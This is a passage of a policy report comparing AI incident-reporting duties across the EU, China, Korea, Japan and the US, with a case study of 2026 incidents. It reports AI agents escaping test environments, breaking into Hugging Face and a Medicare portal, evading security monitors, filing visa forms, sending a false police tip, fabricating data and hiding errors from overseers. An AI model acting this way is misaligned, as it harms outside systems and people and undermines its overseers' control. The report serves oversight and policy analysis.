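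Staffing may limit how far the Commission can use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The AI Office has also opened a confidential whistleblower channel, as well as complaint tools for the public and for companies that build on others' models, which could help it find incidents that developers have not reported.

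### Are unreleased models covered?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu argues that this leaves a gap, because a model may be most likely to escape while the company is still testing it. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents the AI Office asked about.

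There are good arguments, however, that providers' duties can begin before a model is released. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if their duties began only at release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. The Act's recitals suggest that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU.

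These arguments are stronger for a model that the company later releases than for one it never intends to sell. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI notified the AI Office of that incident, so it remains unsettled whether the law required it to. The simplest solution would be for the EU to state that the reporting duty covers testing and internal use.

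### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, kept the Article 55 duties but delayed most rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those in employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products.

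White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes a delay to most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which Chapter III defines. Companies are therefore unlikely to face a duty under Article 73 in practice before December 2027.

Some countries may need the extra time. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new investigatory powers and authority over AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

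### China: filing before launch and reporting within hours

China has no single law on AI. Developers give the state information mainly under rules for generative AI services and under general cybersecurity rules.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since August 2023. They require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. That covers most general chatbots. Officials review the material before launch, so the process works much like an approval, which no US state requires.

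The assessment focuses on the model's training data and outputs. A national standard recommends a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, infringement of privacy and content that undermines state power. Officials also learn where the training data came from and how the company filtered it.

After launch, a provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. These duties are closer to content moderation than to reporting AI accidents. The Measures set no fixed deadline in hours or days.

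Separate rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, set deadlines for network operators in general, including AI companies. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a "relatively major" or worse incident, and most other companies have four hours. A leak of more than a million people's personal data would qualify. The company can add the cause later and must send a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

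If an AI agent broke into a Chinese company's systems and took a large amount of data, the company would probably have to report it the same day. These rules would not require a report if a model deceived its developer during a test but harmed no network. Qiao and colleagues list newer Chinese rules on human-like AI services and official guidance on agents, both from 2026, so the rules are still changing.

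### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, which the government set at 10²⁶ operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. They must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents.

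The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct them. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative to handle the submissions. Fines cannot exceed 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

Japan's AI promotion act, in full effect since September 2025, requires still less. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and the government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights so it can advise companies. The act sets no fines and no fixed list of events to report. After an incident, the government can ask a company what happened, but it depends heavily on the company's goodwill. Japan supplements the act with voluntary business guidelines, and some companies publish reports under a G7 scheme run by the OECD.

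### How 24 countries compare

In their November 2026 comparison, Qiao and colleagues checked public evidence on 130 specific indicators, grouped into 22 broader ones, and placed each country in one of five tiers on each broader indicator. For incident reporting, a country reached the second-highest tier, "relatively stable", if it had an official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of authorities handling an actual incident.

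Only about a quarter of the countries, roughly six of 24, reached that tier or the top one. About two-thirds had stable arrangements for monitoring risks in general, and around 40 per cent had them for responding to incidents. Governments seem to find it easier to set up a monitoring body than to get companies to report incidents.

The method affects these results. EU law counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one regulation can improve three countries' results. A country can reach the top tier without requiring reports of near misses, although the indicator's name includes them. General cybersecurity rules don't count unless they mention AI, which could exclude China's fastest reporting duty. The evidence stops only four weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

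It also matters who produced the comparison. Its publisher, the World Internet Conference, is based in Beijing and grew out of an annual event that China's internet regulator helped organise. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote the text, although one of the three co-leads works at the University of Cambridge. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, which are subject to some of the rules the comparison assesses. The comparison doesn't rank countries or give them overall scores, which limits how much it can favour one of them. Its finding that incident reporting is weak is also consistent with the gaps in the laws themselves.

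### What the EU and China each learn

The AI Office learns more about dangerous capabilities than Chinese regulators do. The Code requires developers to examine whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people on a large scale or escape human control, and to explain why they consider the risk acceptable. China's filing rules don't require an equivalent explanation. After a serious incident, the EU also gets an analysis of how the model contributed, whereas a Chinese cybersecurity report focuses on the affected network.

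Chinese officials learn more about ordinary AI services offered to the public. China's filing duty depends on a service's possible influence on the public rather than on training compute, so it covers many models far below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Officials see test results on politically sensitive content and receive reports on users' illegal activities. Much of this serves censorship as well as safety, so other governments have good reason not to copy all of it. The one-hour and four-hour deadlines would suit other governments better, at least for a short first notice of a cyberattack.

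The two regimes also cover different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so they have no models to file there. But a Chinese developer that puts a sufficiently powerful model on the EU market has the same duties under Article 55 as an American one, even if the model is free to download. The AI Office could therefore receive a risk assessment that China's filing rules never required the developer to produce.

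## What does the US federal government ask AI developers to report?

The federal government wants AI developers to tell it about dangerous incidents immediately, but no federal law specifically requires them to. The only binding federal duty to report on frontier models came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Since October 2026, developers have had a demand from a White House task force and voluntary guidance from three agencies. Some members of Congress want a law that requires reporting.

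### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. One commitment was to share information with other companies and with governments about safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to bypass safeguards.

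The commitments did not cover all models. The first version applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded exactly as in the original text. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Four of the indicators concerned information sharing:

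- whether the company shares information with other companies;
- whether it shares information with government;
- whether it has a forum or other mechanism for sharing;
- whether that forum shares information on risks.

The average score across all 30 indicators was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent. Part of their lead is probably due to the scoring, since companies earned points for belonging to such a forum. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

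These scores measure what companies disclosed publicly, which is a poor guide to what they told the government. A company that privately warned a federal agency about a dangerous capability would get no credit unless it also said so publicly, which it may not have been free to do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A point for sharing information also doesn't show that the information was useful.

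The study is more convincing on how the White House designed the commitments. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept them, so even careful researchers could not determine this more than a year later. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance, and suggest that companies publish a progress report, for example after six months.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

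President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, went beyond voluntary promises. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require companies to give the federal government information on an ongoing basis. Anyone developing a sufficiently powerful model, or intending to, had to report:

- current and planned training activities, and how the company protected them against sophisticated attackers;
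- who owned and held the model's weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Until NIST issued its testing guidance, the last item included any tests of whether a model made it easier to develop biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or copy itself.

The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California later used in SB 53. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

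The Department of Commerce began requiring reports in early 2024. That September it proposed a rule to make reporting quarterly, but had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much the government learned from them.

The order contained no general duty for frontier developers to report incidents. If an agent had broken into another company's network during training, the developer would have had to mention it only if it was part of the test results or another listed item. But unlike an incident report, the order let officials learn about a large training run before it finished.

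### The White House accord of September 2026

For the next year and a half, the federal government asked developers for little information about incidents. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 led NIST to hold a workshop in May 2026 on managing incidents. In June, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary arrangement for early access to models.

Several companies then disclosed over the summer that their agents had broken into outside systems. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is one page long and has no penalties or timeline, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Trump has called the accord "morally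 binding". Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign.

The accord has no timeline, so outsiders don't know when to expect results. Wang and colleagues found this weakness, among others, in the 2023 commitments. The accord's audits could partly make up for it if the companies publish the findings.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The four answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Stan reported that the Force had no statutory authority or budget when Trump announced it.

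The Force's first action concerned Anthropic. A State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications. The Force responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders added that late notification, inadequate fixes and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

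The evidence that this is a binding rule is weak. The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October, and participants did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited via Bloomberg in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The government has not named a fine or other specific penalty for companies that do not report. Some coverage still treated the announcement as a new regulation. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), for example, describes a binding mechanism for the whole industry, announced on 9 October, but says the penalties are unclear.

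At the same meeting, the Force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The members also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers, covering:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses;
- "model control and accountability".

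Michael is responsible for designing the reporting system. Stan reports that it is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Users and researchers find jailbreaks all the time, and most do not put anyone in danger, so Michael will have to decide which ones are worth reporting. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a separate working group on the September accord.

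Companies may be more careful about what they report to the Force because one of its leaders, Ferguson, also heads the FTC, which may take action against them. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over agents that escaped their test environments. In early October, Stan expected the agency to send formal demands within weeks. Such demands can be legally enforceable, but they apply only to the organisations under investigation. The Force has urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, but this does not bind the FTC.

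### The joint guidance of 16 October

The day after the Force adopted its charter, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It is voluntary, as Johnson (2026) confirms in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

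Its most useful contribution to reporting is its definition of a control incident, which covers significant actions that an AI agent takes without being instructed to, even if they affect nobody outside the company. The definition includes breaches of implicit limits, so a company cannot dismiss an incident just because it never wrote down the rule.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, NIST, NSA and CISA would treat its actions as instructed, so those actions would not be the primary cause of a control incident. The definition is harder to apply when an operator tells an agent to hack a practice target, but it hacks a real company instead because someone set up the test wrongly. This probably counts as a control incident, because the guidance lists the exploitation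 of a misconfiguration caused by human error as an example of how one can happen.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. But an agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery without permission could cause a control incident without hacking anything, so traditional rules on reporting cyberattacks could miss it.

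If an agent found an unguarded route out of its test environment just before the test ended, that would probably be a near miss. Near misses can show where controls are weak before anyone is harmed, but none of the three US state laws imposes a separate duty to report them.

The last three practices, which concern reporting, are for companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Two of the preparatory practices support this. Companies should set criteria for recognising incidents and scoring their severity, and create a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. This channel could matter a great deal, because the owner of a hacked server may notice the intrusion before the AI company does.

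There is no common severity scale yet. The agencies list severity scores as future work and note that some practices may apply only to more severe incidents. Two companies could therefore both follow the guidance and report quite different events.

The NSA's press release of 20 October differs from the guidance it summarises on what counts as a control incident. The release describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026), but the guidance does not require real-world impacts. An agent that disabled its monitoring inside a sealed test environment might therefore count under the guidance but not under the release. Companies would do better to rely on the guidance's definition. The release also strongly encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices, whereas the guidance mainly addresses a much smaller group.

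Officials could also receive too many reports. According to Johnson, many researchers at frontier companies think it possible that hundreds or even thousands of agents escaped test environments over the summer. If companies reported every escape they detected, officials would need a quick way to identify the dangerous ones, and undetected escapes would still go unreported.

### What NIST plans next

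NIST published the findings of its May workshop as Internal Report 8621, which it announced on 2 November. More than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere took part in the workshop. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Its scope is much broader than that of the October guidance, which covers only agents that act without instructions.

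Participants discussed gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to incidents. NIST plans to update its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, consider new resources for model developers, and clarify what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. When a customer builds an agent on another company's model and the agent causes damage, it is not always clear who should report the incident. NIST is a standards body, so its guidance on these responsibilities will be voluntary unless a regulator or legislature adopts it.

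The workshop slides distinguish information sharing, an ongoing exchange in several directions, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority about a qualifying event. NIST lists researchers, industry and governments among those who share information. The federal government has encouraged both sharing and reporting, but a reporting system would need an agreed list of qualifying events and a clear recipient, which Michael's work could supply.

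### Which federal demands have legal force?

| Demand | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | Voluntary; never formally withdrawn |
| Executive Order 14110 | Binding until revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand for immediate disclosure | No known penalty and no statute behind the Force |
| Joint guidance, 16 October 2026 | Voluntary |
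| FTC's formal demands for information | Enforceable, but only against their recipients |
| Cyber-incident rule for critical infrastructure | Not yet in force |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | A bill |

A developer that ignored the Force would risk losing the administration's goodwill, which could matter to a company that sells to the government or wants favourable legislation. But the Force has not identified a law that such a company would break. (Whether existing statutes would let the government impose a reporting duty is a separate question.)

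The October guidance could gain some legal force if California, New York or Illinois accepted it as a substitute for their own incident-reporting rules. That seems unlikely while the guidance's severity criteria are unfinished.

The cyber-incident rule comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. Operators of critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed its statutory deadline and then the September target. The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

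The rule could help the government learn about AI incidents, though it isn't designed for AI developers. If an AI agent broke into a power company's systems and disrupted them, the power company would probably have to tell CISA, whether or not the agent's developer reported it. But the power company's report might not identify the attacker as an AI agent, and the rule wouldn't require anyone to report an agent's escape that caused no substantial cyber incident. A large AI developer might also have to report attacks on its own systems, depending on which companies the final rule covers.

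### Bills in Congress

The bill closest to a general reporting duty is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June 2026. It would require developers of frontier models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them. Commerce would then have 48 hours to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

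The bill's seven-day deadline falls between New York's 72 hours and California's 15 days. Unlike the state laws, it would require a company to report a dangerous capability even if nothing had gone wrong. It leaves many of the hardest decisions to Commerce, which would choose the models covered and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. Whether companies had to report events like those of summer 2026 would depend on those thresholds. Congress has not enacted the bill.

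The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the government much more than incident reports. Before deploying a model, developers of the most advanced models would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the act in September 2025, and it too remains a bill. Johnson also links to coverage of a proposed federal body that would investigate hacks carried out by AI, which would make the government less reliant on companies' accounts of their own incidents.

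The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators working inside a company could see problems it had missed or preferred not to report, which no current federal request guarantees.

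David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let established companies shape the rules to their own advantage. This concern is reasonable for some parts of the plan, because a large company can more easily pay for evaluators and withstand long delays than a small one. It applies less to reporting alone, which costs less. Amodei has outlined the plan in an essay, and it would need a sponsor and legislative text before Congress could vote on it.

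## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about reporting?

In 2026, AI agents from at least four developers acted on outside computer systems without permission. The public learned of these incidents from the developers, victims, researchers, journalists and government testers, not through the reporting laws. Companies disclosed some incidents quickly and in detail, but disclosed others months late or only after someone else had found them. Much of the delay came before the company noticed the incident, and current reporting deadlines cannot shorten that part because they start at discovery.

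### What happened

In July, OpenAI tested several models with reduced safeguards on a difficult set of hacking exercises. The models got out of the test environment and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model that the company never meant to release, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added in an update that the agents had also used accounts on four other online services.

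The Australian breach came earlier, on 19 June. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information.

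In a third OpenAI case, agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

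Hoefer describes two stranger incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. In the other, a different model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July.

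Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and a Meta model broke into another company, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).

No injuries have been reported from any of these incidents. The visa forms and the police tip didn't involve hacking, so a rule limited to cyberattacks wouldn't cover them.

### How long disclosure took

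The first table gives the dates for each incident, all in 2026. Dashes mark missing dates.

| Incident | Event | Developer noticed | Victim told | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July | 20 or 21 July | Police by 16 July, by Hugging Face; EU, — | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Same email; prime minister's office nine days later | By 24 September |
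| DSEwiki | By June | — | — | — | 4 September, by researchers |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | — | — | — | — | 30 July to 9 September |
| Visa forms | May and August | — | — | — | By 9 October |
| Philadelphia tip | July | Late September | Early October | Same notice | By 9 October |

The second table gives the delays that follow from these dates, with ranges where only the month is known.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to victim's notice | Event to publication |
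|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 to 2 days | 5 days (Hugging Face); 10 days (OpenAI) |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | About 14 weeks |
| DSEwiki | — | — | At least 9 weeks |
| Visa forms | — | — | At least 4 months from the first forms; 1 to 2 months from the last |
| Philadelphia tip | 7 to 13 weeks | Less than 3 weeks | 9 to 14 weeks |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the breach. OpenAI's security team found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and recorded it up to 54 days after it happened. If OpenAI had been required to tell the agency within 72 hours of that record, the email would have arrived at least 26 days sooner, but still up to eight weeks after the breach. Philadelphia police complained of a delay of roughly two months, most of which also passed before Anthropic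 noticed the tip.

The eight-day figure for Hugging Face depends on what counts as detection. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but The Next Web reports that on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how extensively the agents were communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A duty to report warning signs would have helped only if someone at OpenAI had recognised them as serious.

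Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned of the breach. The company says its own security team discovered the unusual activity. Sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* say OpenAI didn't notice until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. Both can be true, since OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public. OpenAI announced its role ten days after the break-in began, so Wheatley (2026) cannot be right in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that Hugging Face had to inform OpenAI several weeks later.

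Some of the delay in Australia occurred within the government. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and Services Australia staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived, while government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

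### Who found the incidents

Hugging Face itself detected the intruder. It reported the attack to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If Hugging Face had not disclosed the attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect its own alert to the break-in.

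Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective exposed the wiki incident by reconstructing the deleted pages and publishing their findings on 4 September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the incident. The researchers also found that the posts stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), they inferred that employees had probably learned of the activity and shut the agents down. This circumstantial evidence suggests that the company knew about the incident before the researchers published.

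The Australian government announced the Medicare breach, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins when a newspaper asked about them. British government testers reported another incident involving a Claude model. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip itself and reported the visa forms to the government.

Outsiders have also had trouble investigating incidents once they are public. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the Hugging Face case. They published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That excludes the warnings in May and June and the week after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's technical report covers these periods, so the company did not hide them, but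 outsiders have to rely more heavily on its account of why staff failed to act.

### The Hugging Face case under California law

OpenAI is a large frontier developer, so California law required it to report the break-in if that counted as a critical safety incident. The break-in does not fit the three categories that require actual harm, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

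The incident arguably fits the remaining category, deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR and Redwood found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. The law excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and how much that reveals about the risk of mass casualties is debatable.

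Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold. Fischer and Presta think no breakout so far has clearly met it.

If it had counted, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report it, until about 3 August. OpenAI disclosed it publicly on 21 July, so the deadline would have made no difference. A law that also covered warning signs could have mattered more, because 15 days from the late-May sighting would have ended in mid-June, about a month before the break-in.

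California might also have learned of the danger from OpenAI's confidential summaries of risks from internal use, since OpenAI was using the research model internally, but outsiders cannot check this.

The state has since used its ordinary legal powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Bonta sued in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. Alabama's attorney general has also sent a subpoena, and 15 states told OpenAI to preserve documents. These powers can produce much more detail than a short incident report, but officials can use them only after they learn of an incident.

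### The same case in New York and the EU

New York's reporting duty doesn't start until 1 January 2027, so OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in at Hugging Face to the state in July. It probably wouldn't have had to under the new law either, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident is almost identical to California's. If the law had been in force and had covered the break-in, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report it, 72 hours after linking its agents to it on 20 July.

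One question is whether the EU rules cover the models involved. The Next Web argues that the duties apply only to models on the market, which would exclude the research model that did most of the hacking, but not all lawyers accept this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. This weakens OpenAI's position, because it could hardly argue that Sol was only a research prototype.

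The break-in also may not meet the definition of a serious incident. It caused no death or injury and no known disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI says the agents obtained "limited private data", which might bring in fundamental-rights obligations if the data concerned individuals. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably doesn't cover the attack, though they note that the Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

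The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, is clearer. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI had to report by 25 July. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but not in enough detail to satisfy it. The EU therefore learned more than California's reporting law required, partly because the Code covers more than the Act's definition does.

Other US laws would have required little additional reporting. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that listed companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents within four business days of deciding that they are material to investors. Anthropic did not list its shares until November, and a short intrusion by a test model might not be material to a company the size of Google. State data breach laws apply when certain kinds of personal information are exposed, and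 most of the reported attacks did not expose such information.

### What OpenAI now promises to report

OpenAI promised a disclosure framework the day after the wiki report appeared and published it on 16 September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing cases where its models behave in ways it did not intend. It covers which cases OpenAI will report, how it will decide on disclosure and what each report will include.

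OpenAI published six reports with it, all on behaviour from the previous six months. In the cases Wheatley describes, agents fabricated data, posted files online without permission and hid errors from the people overseeing them. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The public therefore learned of most of them at least two months after they happened.

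The framework is useful because it covers behaviour that harms nobody outside the company, which the state laws mostly leave out. An agent that hides a mistake from its operator today might hide something worse when it has more access. But the framework is voluntary and OpenAI decides which cases qualify, so readers would have no way to tell if it left out an embarrassing one.

The promise could still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products. If OpenAI wrote the commitments into the safety framework that California requires, the state's attorney general could fine the company for breaking them.

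### Did voluntary disclosure work?

There is a good case that voluntary reporting worked. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it, although no California reporting duty clearly applied. Its 37-page technical report included damaging facts, including that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about a tip that they might never have traced to an AI model. A company that reported only what the state laws require could have withheld all of this.

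The dates better fit a less favourable reading, that disclosure worked only where companies chose it. OpenAI disclosed fastest when Hugging Face had already published an account and gone to the police. In the Medicare case, nobody outside the company had connected the breach to OpenAI, and OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the breach to tell the agency. During that time, OpenAI published its long report on Hugging Face. It also knew about a security flaw in a government server that the server's owner did not know about and that another attacker could have used.

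OpenAI says it wanted to finish its internal investigation first. That is plausible, given how many runs it was reviewing, and nothing in the published record shows that it meant to conceal the breach permanently. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. The delay did not require bad intentions, because no rule specified when OpenAI had to stop investigating and warn the victim.

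Anthropic's October disclosures are the best counterevidence, because they concerned minor incidents that outsiders had apparently not linked to the company. But they came after the Hugging Face scandal, while federal and state investigations were under way, so it is hard to know whether Anthropic would have been as open otherwise.

No one can calculate what share of incidents companies disclosed. The public knows of a few dozen cases at most, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of escapes that many researchers think possible. Companies may have left out trivial escapes and may not have detected others.

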